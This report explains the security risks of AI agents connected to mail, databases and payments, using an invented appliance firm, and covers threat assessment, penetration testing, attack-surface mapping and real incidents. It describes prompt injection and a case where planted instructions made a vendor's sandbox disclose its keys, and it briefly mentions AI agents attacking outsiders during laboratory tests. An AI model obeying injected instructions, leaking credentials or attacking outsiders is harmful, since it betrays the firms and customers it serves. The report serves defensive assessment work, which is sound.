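# Security risks of internet-connected AI systems and how to test for them

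## What a connected AI system is and what can go wrong

A connected AI system is an AI model together with the networks, data sources, accounts and software it can reach. The model on its own takes in text and produces text. Once a developer connects it to a mailbox, a customer database or a payment service, its output can send a message, open a record or move money. Anyone who can influence the model's input may then be able to influence those actions.

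*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), an overview from the software-security group OWASP, describes how AI systems gained more connections. Consumer chatbots had few. Company chatbots then drew on internal documents, and later systems could plan, keep a memory and use tools, some of which now come from third parties over the internet. These later systems are usually called agents. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that queries a database, sends mail or runs code.

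### An invented example firm

This example uses a fictional firm that sells household appliances online, holds 200,000 customer records and runs an agent that handles 5,000 emails a day. Its numbers are only meant to make the calculations concrete.

The agent takes in four kinds of content from outside the firm:

- emails
- attachments
- web pages, for instance a courier's tracking page
- a supplier's document library, with manuals and warranty terms

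It has three actions with real consequences. It can look up a customer, send mail, and refund up to 500 euros.

No employee approves these actions one by one. At two minutes per email, checking all 5,000 would take about 167 hours a day, or twenty-one people on eight-hour shifts, and the firm bought the agent to avoid roughly that much work. The refund limit applies to each refund, so a hundred wrongly paid ones could cost 50,000 euros. Looking up a customer changes nothing, but the firm has given the lookup tool access to all 200,000 records because any customer may write in on any day.

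### One request, from arrival to action

Suppose a customer writes that the 60-euro kettle she bought three weeks ago leaks. She attaches her receipt as a PDF.

The firm's mail server accepts the message and passes it to a program that the firm's developers wrote. This program runs on rented servers and handles all the data going into and out of the model, which runs elsewhere. A developer of AI models can publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for others to run, or keep the model on its own machines and sell access over the internet. The example firm buys access, so its hosting involves at least two outside companies, one for the servers and one for the model.

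Next the program puts together the model's input. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the firm's standing instructions, such as to be polite and to check the order before refunding. Below that it adds the customer's email, the text of her PDF and any notes in the agent's memory from earlier exchanges with her. It also searches the supplier's library and adds the warranty passages that match her complaint. This last step, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a firm give the model new knowledge without retraining it.

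All of this reaches the model as one stretch of text, the context. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) note in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that the context often mixes system and developer instructions, user messages, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory and other outside content. No hard barrier separates the firm's system prompt from the PDF, which a stranger may have written. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to this shared channel. They compare the problem with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field meant for a name or a number.

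The model now produces its output. For an agent, this is often a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, such as a request to look up the customer with a given email address. The firm's program reads the request and calls the tool, using an account with its own credentials and permissions, so the model never accesses the database directly. The database receives an ordinary query from an authorised account, whatever text led to it.

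The program then adds the customer's record to the context and runs the model again. The model outputs a request for a refund of 60 euros and, on the next round, a request for an email confirming it. Vassilev and colleagues describe an agent as this loop, in which software prompts a model, acts on the output and feeds the result into the next prompt. Each pass can add new outside text to the context. At the end, the program saves a note about the kettle in memory, which it will add to the context when the customer next writes.

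How reliably the firm's rules hold depends on where it puts them. The refund tool's code enforces the 500-euro limit, so a request for 501 euros fails whatever is in the model's context. The rule about checking the order first is only in the system prompt, so it holds only as long as the model follows it.

A firm does not have to write every tool itself. It can connect its agent to an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to AI assistants through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Another company may well run the server, in which case the agent depends on text and code from one more outside party.

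### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists sort failures by the property the system has lost. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can get it. Integrity means that data and results stay correct and nobody tampers with them. Availability means the system works when its users need it.

The example agent breaks confidentiality if it sends a customer's address and order history to a stranger impersonating her. Vassilev and colleagues classify such cases as "privacy compromise", which also includes the theft of training data, model weights and the documents used by a RAG system.

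A refund of 480 euros for a washing machine that the sender never bought would be an integrity failure. Vassilev and colleagues define this type as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and in line with the attacker's. Such failures can be hard to notice. In older kinds of software, an assessor can look for an altered record or a stolen password, but an agent can give a wrong answer without either. For example, it might omit an inconvenient clause from a warranty summary, which would leave very little trace.

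Availability suffers if an email sets the agent on a long, pointless task while other messages wait. At 5,000 messages a day, spread evenly, a four-hour stall leaves more than 800 customers without an answer. An attacker may also disable a single function, so that the agent still replies to customers but never issues a refund.

These categories predate language models but still apply to them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier work that classed copying a model as an attack on confidentiality, corrupting training data as an attack on integrity, and exhausting computing resources as an attack on availability. One attack can do several kinds of damage, such as when a thief uses a stranger's order history to claim her refund.

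For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add the attacker's goal of getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may produce, which they call misuse enablement. Someone who gets the kettle agent to write a fraudulent letter has obtained a service that the firm meant to withhold, though he has taken no records or money from it.

The terminology is still changing. NIST published Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft successor to the taxonomy, on 9 November 2026. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and is open for comment until 18 December. Newer American documents also use "SI", for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* attributes this to an executive order requiring US agencies to change the term, so "SI" doesn't indicate how capable a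 system is.

### Attacks, accidents and attacks carried out with AI

A wrong refund does not prove an attack, because language models also make mistakes on their own. Vassilev and colleagues leave plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy, and NIST may draw a similar line in its guidance on responding to incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and perhaps another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still do harm. The line is harder to draw in practice, since the firm's accounts would show the same 480 euros either way, and investigators would need a record of what the agent had in its context to distinguish an error from a fraud.

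Attacks on AI systems also differ from attacks carried out with AI. A criminal who uses a language model to write convincing letters to the firm's bookkeeper is attacking a person with AI. If he sends an email designed to make the agent pay a refund, he is attacking an AI system, even if he typed the email by hand. Draft guidelines that NIST released in December 2025 treat securing AI systems, defending with AI and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate but overlapping areas, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project page for the guidelines, uses the same division. This report covers attacks on AI systems, whatever means the attacker uses.

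Three terms recur in any account of such attacks:

- **Prompt injection** is an attack in which the model follows text supplied as data as though it were an instruction. It is indirect when the text arrives through content the model reads, such as an attachment or a web page, and the person using the system may never see it.
- **Malware** is software written to do harm or to give someone access without permission. It can reach a connected AI system in an attachment or inside a component that the developers installed in good faith.
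- **Sabotage** is deliberate damage to a system's working or results, as distinct from theft. A competitor who arranges for the agent to give customers wrong warranty terms gains no data from it and commits sabotage all the same.

### Four kinds of assessment

A firm can buy several services to find out how exposed it is. These services provide different information, but people often use their names loosely.

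| Assessment | The question | What the firm receives |
|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Who may attack this system, how, how likely are they to succeed, and what would it cost us? | A ranked list of threats with the reasoning behind each estimate |
| Vulnerability scan | Which known weaknesses do our machines and programs appear to have? | A list of possible weaknesses, often with advice on fixing them |
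| Penetration test | What could a real attacker achieve? | Evidence of what the testers managed to do, with risk ratings and recommended repairs |
| AI red teaming | What harmful or unexpected behaviour can we provoke in this AI system? | A record of the behaviour and of the inputs that produced it |

A threat assessment is a reasoned estimate that can be made without touching the system. The assessor works from diagrams, contracts, past losses and conversations with staff. Vassilev and colleagues describe risk as a measure of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. They don't recommend an acceptable level of risk because that depends on the use. For the example firm, the assessor would list both refund fraud and a leak of all 200,000 records, and give reasons for spending money on one before the other. The firm's management would still have to decide how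 much loss to accept.

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a NIST guide, is still the basic account of scans and penetration tests. It is too old to cover language models, but Allahbakhsh and colleagues still build on it. A vulnerability scanner identifies the operating systems and main programs on a machine and compares them with a database of known weaknesses. It can quickly find outdated software, missing patches and careless settings. Scarfone and colleagues warn that scanners raise many false alarms and need frequent updates.

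Scanners also tend to assess each weakness separately, although several small ones may be serious together. Suppose the example agent accepts a new email address for a customer too readily, and also sends order histories to the address on file. Each behavior might seem a minor flaw, but together they let a stranger see what a customer has bought. An ordinary scanner would probably miss both, because it checks software for known patterns, such as outdated version numbers, and neither behavior matches one. It might still find that the program that opens PDF attachments is two years out of date, which the firm also needs to know.

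A penetration test is an authorised attempt to attack a system within agreed limits, to show what a real attacker could achieve. Scarfone and colleagues divide it into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Testers often move back and forth between discovery and attack, since each success reveals more of the system. The attack phase distinguishes a penetration test from a scan, because testers try to exploit the weaknesses that a scan can only identify as possible. At the example firm, a tester might write to the agent from an ordinary outside address and try to obtain a refund for an order that never existed. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count such a refund as a penetration even if the tester had not broken into any system. Penetration testing requires skilled labour, and it can damage the systems being tested because testers often use real attacks on working systems.

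AI red teaming has a broader scope. Vassilev and colleagues define it as structured testing, often with an attacker's methods, that looks for flaws in an AI system, including unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse. A red team at the example firm might try to get the agent to insult customers or promise a ten-year warranty that the supplier never offered. Some of its findings would embarrass the firm but be of no use to a thief. Part of the work can be automated, and Vassilev and colleagues mention Garak and PyRIT, open-source tools that help developers find weaknesses in models. But a red team that tests only the model, with no mailbox or refund tool attached, cannot show whether bad output would lead to a payment. A buyer should therefore check which parts of the system will be tested, whatever the service is called.

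## Mapping what is exposed to attack

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can affect it or take something from it. For the example firm's agent, these points include the public mailbox, the courier's tracking page, the account behind the refund tool and the company that runs the model. An assessment starts with a list and a drawing because nobody can rate or test a point they haven't noticed.

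### From a list to a drawing

The assessor first lists every AI deployment in the firm, including the unofficial ones. Contracts and IT records cover the official ones. The assessor can usually find the rest by checking expense claims, the outside apps that staff have given access to their work accounts, and network logs for traffic to model providers, and by talking to staff who don't expect to be told off. Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt*, a Swiss hosting company's commentary on a breach described below, advises businesses to write down which assistants can reach which accounts and who set up each connection, and adds that often nobody in the business knows all of this. A co-founder of Koi Security, quoted in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, claims that MCP servers don't appear in any inventory. That is surely too sweeping, but they are easy to overlook.

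Suppose the example firm finds three deployments: the email agent, a test copy that the developers set up in the spring, and a note-taking assistant that a marketing employee connected to her mailbox.

For each deployment, the assessor then lists the inputs, actions, credentials and suppliers. A credential is whatever lets a program into an account, such as a password, a key or a token. The email agent's list might look like this, with the owners filled in at the end:

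| Connection | What passes through it | Credential | Outside party | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Text from anyone who knows the address | Mailbox account | Any sender | Head of customer service |
| Attachments | Files from the same people | Mailbox account | Any sender | Head of customer service |
| Web pages | Text from whoever controls the page | None | Couriers and other site owners | Lead developer |
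| Supplier's library | Manuals and warranty terms | Key from the supplier | Supplier | Purchasing manager |
| Customer lookup | Any of 200,000 records | Database account | Server host | Head of customer service |
| Sending mail | Messages to any address | Mailbox account | Any recipient | Head of customer service |
| Refunds | Up to 500 euros each | Payment key | Payment service | Head of finance |
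| Model | The whole context of every request | Model access key | Model provider | Lead developer |

The mailbox account appears three times. Someone who stole its credentials could read customers' mail and write to them in the firm's name without going through the model, so the assessor should also record where each credential is stored. Trend Micro, a security company, warns that the configuration files of MCP servers can put a company's private data at considerable risk.

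The third step is to draw the data flows, with a box for each program, data store or outside company and an arrow for each movement of data. Tracing one request, such as the complaint about the leaking kettle, reveals most of the arrows, including the one that takes the customer's record to the model provider. Two others are easy to forget. The agent's memory can bring text from today's email into an exchange next month. And if the developers log each context for debugging, the logs will contain customer records, which a different group of people can probably read.

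Next the assessor marks the trust boundaries, the places where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Some are obvious, such as where email, web pages and library passages enter the firm's program. People more often miss the boundary between the model and the tools. By the time the model calls the refund tool, its context contains a stranger's text, so the firm should trust the call about as much as it trusts the stranger. The assessor also notes what the software checks at each boundary. Here it enforces the 500-euro limit on refunds but doesn't check that the recipient of an email is the customer whose record the agent has just read.

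An assessor can infer very little about a product's security from its use of MCP, so they have to find out what the particular MCP server checks. *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, by the internet infrastructure company Akamai, explains that the protocol leaves developers to decide how clients log in, how the server stores credentials and what privileges it has in the database behind it. Akamai reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities, including missing authentication, in the servers of three widely used projects.

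Finally, each connection needs an owner. This should be a named person who knows why the connection exists, approves changes to it and can switch it off at any hour.

### Counting the paths

All outside text enters the same context, so text from any source may influence any action. The risk that a connection adds therefore depends on what else the agent is connected to. The example agent has four outside sources and three consequential actions, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 paths from outside content to an action.

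If the firm stops the agent from opening web pages, 3 × 3 = 9 paths remain. If it keeps all four sources and adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, there are 4 × 4 = 16. Emails, attachments, web pages and the supplier's library can then all influence a customer's delivery address, though the developer who adds the tool may be thinking only of customers who email about moving house. Counting the paths reveals this before the tool goes live. For each of the four new paths, someone should be able to say what would stop a malicious text from causing a false change of address.

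The count helps the assessor decide where to look, but it doesn't measure risk. An agent with sixteen paths isn't necessarily a third more dangerous than one with twelve, because some paths are open to far more people than others. Anyone can email the agent, but only the supplier's staff, or someone who has broken into the supplier, can change the library. The total also depends on how the assessor divides things up. Counting PDFs and photographs as separate sources would give 5 × 3 = 15 paths without any change to the system. If the firm raised the refund limit from 500 to 5,000 euros, the total would still be twelve, even though an attack could then lose the firm more money.

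Checking each path separately can also miss dangerous combinations. Looking up a record does no harm until the agent emails it to someone. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* reports that the security firm Cyata found three flaws in an MCP server that lets agents work with code repositories. Each flaw would have interested attackers much less on its own, but together they let an attacker read or delete arbitrary files. If the agent also had an MCP server for handling files, the attacker could run commands on the machine. Techzine recommends judging an agent's permissions as a whole instead of tool by tool.

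The count also leaves out attackers who bypass the model. They may look for a poorly protected server or steal the credentials a connection uses.

### What scans of the internet find

Outsiders are already mapping AI systems. GreyNoise, a company that studies scanning and attack traffic, ran honeypots (decoy servers that attract and record attackers) that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* (GreyNoise, 8 January 2026) reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026.

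Most of them came from a single campaign, in which two internet addresses generated 80,469 sessions, or 88 per cent of the total, in eleven days starting on 28 December. They probed at least 73 model endpoints (addresses where software can send a model requests), apparently looking for misconfigured servers that would pass requests on to a commercial model at the owner's expense. The test messages were bland, and the most common, "hi", appeared 32,716 times. GreyNoise thinks the aim was to learn which model answered without setting off an alarm. It attributes the campaign to a professional attacker building a list of targets, because both addresses had a history of exploiting known vulnerabilities. That history supports the attribution, but the honeypots recorded only the probing.

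The other campaign tried to make servers connect to an address the sender controlled, for instance by giving Ollama a false download location for a model. It used 62 addresses in 27 countries, but 99 per cent of the attacks had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests shared tools. GreyNoise believes security researchers or bug hunters were probably behind it.

The 91,403 attempts were against decoys, and most came from one source. They are good evidence that somebody will find an exposed model server, but they don't show how many real servers are exposed or how many attackers got in. Trend Micro has counted exposed servers directly. Its *Über das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors* reports 492 MCP servers with no client authentication or encryption, and its later *Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit* reports that the number of exposed MCP servers nearly tripled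 within a few months.

Such scans may matter to the example firm even though it doesn't run its own model. The test copy from the spring is on a rented server with a model access key, and if the copy accepts requests from the internet, it is the kind of machine the larger campaign targeted. The firm can check whether it does by scanning its own addresses from outside.

### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald is a German web host whose customers are mostly agencies that run websites for their clients. It offered an MCP server that let customers manage their hosting with an AI assistant. To act for a customer, the server needed a session token, which is data that shows other software that the customer has logged in.

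KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) gives the company's account of the attack. On 21 October 2026 an attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server. Two days later he began behaving like an ordinary customer, opening test accounts and trying simple injection attacks. On 27 October he registered another account and exploited the flaw a few minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November, blocked the first account and shut down the MCP server. The next day it locked the projects that showed traces of the attack and closed its customer control panel and remote access, which reopened on 7 November.

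Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the attacker went undetected for eight days and compromised 56 customer projects. He stole tokens, not passwords, but each token gave access to every project its user could reach. Cyberdine Systems explains that two-factor authentication would not have helped, because anyone holding a token is already logged in. Mittwald found traces in some of the projects suggesting that someone had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes.

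Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, believes the attacker used AI, because the logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. But an ordinary script can be just as fast. According to Martin, Mittwald gave no other evidence and did not immediately respond when asked how it had distinguished AI tools from scripts, so the claim remains unproven. It is also unclear whether the flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library.

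On the night before 12 November, attackers struck again, this time through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald closed the control panel and remote access again and said it had found no evidence of access to internal systems. A day later, according to KIberblick, the MCP server was still offline and Mittwald had not yet published the detailed report it had promised.

The attacker broke into the program that connected models to accounts, and nothing Mittwald has disclosed suggests that he had to deceive a model. A map showing only what the model reads would have missed this route. Mittwald told anyone who had used the server after 27 October to assume a compromise, check every project for unfamiliar keys and replace any credentials stored there for databases, mail and outside services. An agency without a complete inventory would first have to find out who had used the server and for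 which clients.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent sold by Salesloft. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. They did this through OAuth, a standard that lets one service access an account on another using a token instead of the user's password.

In August 2025 an attacker obtained such tokens from Drift and used them to enter its customers' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an advisory from Google's threat researchers, dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data, including user details and support cases, then searched it for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. The attacker also deleted the records of these queries, but the underlying logs survived. Because the tokens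 were valid, the attacker didn't need to exploit a vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially impacted organisations. This is not a count of confirmed thefts, though people often repeat the number without "potentially". CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* also puts the number in the hundreds.

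Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft first indicated, wrongly, that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. They advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A customer with a complete inventory of Drift's connections could have cut them all without waiting for Salesloft to work out the extent of the theft.

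### How maps go wrong

Test servers are easy to forget because nobody depends on them. Chainstack, a blockchain infrastructure provider, had left a monitoring dashboard on a test system open to the internet with its default administrator login. The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026) reports that an attacker got in on 26 October 2026 and reached parts of the live system three days later, using machine credentials obtained on the way. The attacker took customers' names, email addresses and password hashes (scrambled passwords). The dashboard wasn't an AI deployment, but the example firm's test copy could fail in the same way if the developers gave it a working login to the real customer database.

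Shared accounts make a map misleading even if it shows every connection. If two employees log in to the mailbox with the agent's account, no one can tell from the logs which actions were theirs and which were the agent's. The owner may also hesitate to change the password in an emergency, because that would lock out the employees along with the agent.

Permissions that an assistant inherits from a user are harder to see. The marketing employee's note-taking assistant may be able to read whatever she can, and if she is promoted, its access may grow with hers even though nobody has changed the connection. Cyberdine Systems observes that assistants often receive an administrator's rights because that raises the fewest questions during set-up.

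An employee who connects a work account to an outside AI tool can also expose a firm that has no contract with the tool's supplier. The hosting company Vercel was breached in 2026 after an employee used a Context.ai tool with a work account. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) describes how attackers compromised Context.ai, took over the employee's Google account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal systems and some customers' credentials. Context.ai said that Vercel was not a customer, so a supplier list based on Vercel's contracts would not have included Context.ai.

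Maps also go out of date. If the example firm's developers add the address-changing tool a week after the review, the drawing will still show twelve paths when there are sixteen. One remedy is to issue a new credential only after the connection has a row and an owner in the table. That doesn't cover every change, because the operator of an MCP server can add a tool without anyone at the firm requesting a credential. The owner of each MCP connection should therefore regularly compare the tools the server offers with those on the map.

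## Who attacks AI systems: criminals, hacktivists, states and insiders

The map of the example firm's agent shows twelve paths from outside content to an action, and several servers and credentials that an attacker could reach without using the model. Which of these the firm should worry about first depends on who is likely to attack it. A fraudster after refunds will probably send an email, whereas a developer who left on bad terms may remember where the firm keeps its payment key.

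Assessors usually sort attackers into criminals, hacktivists, states and insiders. Much of the recent evidence concerns attackers who used AI against ordinary targets, such as ministries and factories, so it is more useful for understanding how attackers now work than for identifying who attacks AI systems. The AI agents that attacked outsiders during laboratories' own tests fit none of these groups, because no person chose the victims.

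### Five levels of capacity

Motive alone tells an assessor little about how hard an attacker will be to stop. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues rate attacks by the people, time and money behind them:

| Level | Typical operation | Rough upper limit for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
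| 2 | Professional, opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The levels describe operations, so one group can appear at several levels. An intelligence service capable of a level 5 operation won't spend a billion dollars attacking a shop that sells kettles, and a skilled gang that attacks whatever it finds may be working at level 2. The example firm therefore has to estimate how much effort someone would put into attacking it in particular.

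Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the first RAND report, explains in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the team identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimated how feasible each was for different kinds of attacker. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), was published in July. Like the first report, it matches five levels of protection to five levels of attacker capacity, but it applies them to research know-how and lists 44 ways to attack it. RAND designed both frameworks for companies that develop advanced AI, so an online shop can use the levels but would find many of the recommended defences excessive.

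### Criminals

Criminals want money, which they get by extortion or by stealing data, credentials or computing time. Their skill ranges from level 1 to level 3. Most give up quickly when they meet resistance, because they can usually find an easier victim.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company, the developer of the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. In one breach of a software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its business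 customers. The example firm could lose its records through a provider in the same way, even if the attacker had never heard of the firm.

In those cases, the attackers mainly used AI as an aid, although they also stole their victims' model access keys. The best documented criminal campaign against AI systems themselves involves a Russian-speaking attacker whom Anthropic labels GTG-50020. Before turning to the AI industry, this attacker broke into hotel-booking and financial platforms and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of one victim's data. The attacker then planted malicious instructions that caused an AI vendor's automated sandbox (an isolated environment for evaluating AI) to disclose its credentials, including the vendor's keys to several providers' models.

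A follow-on campaign attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, mostly by repeating one method that had worked. The attacker tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in concluding that its own systems withstood the attack. The part about the vendor's sandbox is less flattering to the industry and applies more widely, because the sandbox held working keys and processed text from strangers, as the example firm's agent does.

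### Hacktivists

Hacktivists act, or claim to act, for a political or social cause. They usually target organisations that represent the opposing side, and their attacks often follow events in the news. Many rely on distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a service with traffic until ordinary users can't reach it. These attacks take little skill with a ready-made tool.

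On 8 November 2023, ChatGPT and the OpenAI API that other companies use had repeated outages. OpenAI reported abnormal traffic that looked like a DDoS attack. A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility, citing, among other reasons, OpenAI's links with Israel. Some security researchers had long suspected that the group was a front for Russia.

In October 2024 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment that pointed to a much smaller operation, accusing two Sudanese brothers of running the group. Prosecutors said the group's tool had launched more than 35,000 attacks in about a year and caused over 10 million dollars of damage to American victims. The brothers also allegedly sold access to the tool to other attackers, so the group may have had both sincere political views and a business. The case suggests that two people with a good tool could interrupt the best-known AI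 service in the world, at least for a few hours. However, a flood of traffic doesn't by itself give the attacker any data.

NullBulge, which published about 1.1 terabytes of Disney's internal messages in 2024, falsely presented itself as a group of Russian hacktivists defending artists against AI-generated art. The court record describes one man in California, Ryan Kramer, who agreed in 2025 to plead guilty to two computer crimes. He had published a program that was supposedly for making AI art but contained malware. A Disney employee installed it, which gave Kramer access to Disney's Slack, its internal messaging service. Posing as a member of NullBulge, Kramer threatened to publish the data, and when the employee didn't respond, he released it along with the employee's bank and medical details. Kramer admitted that at least two other people had installed the program.

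The attacker's actions are a better guide to who is at risk than the group's manifesto. He used bait that would attract people curious about AI tools, then looked for whatever their computers could access. An assessor who believed the manifesto might have told a company with no connection to AI art that it was at little risk.

Some hacktivists do much more than block a website. Anthropic describes a French-speaking individual, GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in the spring of 2026. The attacker got into at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked. One breach yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The attacker also built a site where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement, and tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring back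 the infection. The attacker used AI as an aid and ran the campaign for a month on stolen model access keys. An AI customer-service agent at a political party would hold the kind of records that such a person wants.

### States

States mostly look for secrets, and they may also want access they can use later. They prefer to target governments and companies in defence, telecommunications and advanced technology. They can operate at level 4 or 5 and have time to wait.

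Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) illustrates that patience. The security company CrowdStrike found that Vapor Panda, a spying group linked to China, had attacked a Greek government body with authentication keys from a directory exported in 2022. The keys had apparently not been changed since then. The group also used a network key that its operator said came from an email leak in May 2024. Regularly replacing credentials would have made the stolen keys useless long before the attack.

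The same campaign used AI agents to attack more than 200 organisations in eleven days from 17 October 2026. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them, about 4 per cent, and saw password-guessing at a further twelve or more. The true number of break-ins may well be higher than nine, but the figure of 200 covers every organisation attacked, whether or not the attackers got in.

Anthropic reports a second espionage operation that it considers consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard. The attackers targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian, and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. They also compromised at least three suppliers that run hotel guest wifi, to reach some people indirectly. States often attack through suppliers because a well-defended target may depend on a supplier with weak security.

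In these cases, too, attackers used AI as an aid. Publicly documented state attacks on AI systems are scarcer, and the clearest ones go through the supply chain. For example, a group linked to North Korea inserted a malicious component into 131 packages of the agent-building toolkit Mastra, according to CrowdStrike's (2026) announcement of its *2026 Threat Hunting Report*. Any firm that installed an affected package could have become a victim, whether or not a government was interested in it.

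State attackers are also harder to tell apart from other attackers than the label suggests. Anthropic attributes an espionage campaign against roughly fifty organisations to a group of Chinese-speaking operators that included two undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive security. CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE*, a Romanian summary of the latest European threat report, mentions a state-linked group that used ransomware sold to ordinary criminals. The example firm would need the same backups whether or not its attacker had links to a state, so it shouldn't spend much time on attribution.

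### Insiders

Insiders have legitimate access, so they don't need to break in. Their motive may be money, a grievance, a new employer or pressure from somebody outside. They can do serious damage with little technical skill, and they can wait for a convenient moment because their presence doesn't look suspicious.

The best documented attack on an AI developer was by an insider, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. American prosecutors charged him in 2024 with copying more than 500 confidential files about the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres while he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. An outsider would have had to get past Google's defences to reach these files, but Ding pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him of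 economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Some knowledge is even easier to take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal a valuable research idea. They recommend dividing knowledge among employees so that few have all of it, although at the higher levels this restricts ordinary research.

At the example firm, insiders include customer-service staff with the mailbox password, developers who can read the agent's logs, and employees of the companies that host the servers and the model. A developer could also quietly change the system prompt. There is little public evidence on insiders, but companies can often dismiss someone without telling anybody why, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that insider attacks are rare.

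### What the published counts measure

The largest public count of attackers by motive comes from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Its *Threat Landscape 2026* attributes 57.3 per cent of recorded incidents to ideology, 29.3 per cent to financial motives and 5.9 per cent to state-linked espionage. The agency analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, which it collected mainly from open sources and supplemented with anonymised information from member states and partner organisations (Help Net Security, *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*, 2026).

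Hacktivists account for a far smaller share of actual harm than of incidents. ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups* summarises the preceding edition, which linked hacktivists to almost 80 per cent of 4,875 incidents but found that only 2 per cent of the hacktivist incidents disrupted a service. That is about 78 disruptions from roughly 3,900 attacks. The 2026 edition still rates financially motivated crime, above all ransomware, as the most damaging in the short term. CursDeGuvernare reports that representatives of important European organisations described DDoS attacks as "background noise".

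The number of ideologically motivated incidents rose from about 3,900 to about 4,700, even though their share fell from 80 to 57 per cent. EUISS's *Cyber resilience before accession* (2026), a brief from the EU's security-policy institute, puts the share of financially motivated incidents in ENISA's earlier edition at 13 per cent, or about 630 incidents between July 2024 and June 2025. The new edition has about 2,400 for the calendar year 2025. Since the two periods share six months, the second half of 2025 would need to contain at least 1,770 of these incidents, nearly three times as many as the previous twelve months. Crime may have increased, but a rise that large probably also reflects a change in what ENISA collected or how it classified incidents.

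ENISA has no security product to sell, but its results depend on what becomes public. Hacktivists announce their attacks for attention, whereas companies that pay ransoms prefer to keep quiet and competent spies go undetected. The results also depend on whose incidents an agency counts. CERT-EU defends the EU's own institutions, and its *Threat Landscape Report 2025* ranks espionage and preparation for later attacks first, at 38 per cent of recorded activity, and cybercrime second, at 30 per cent.

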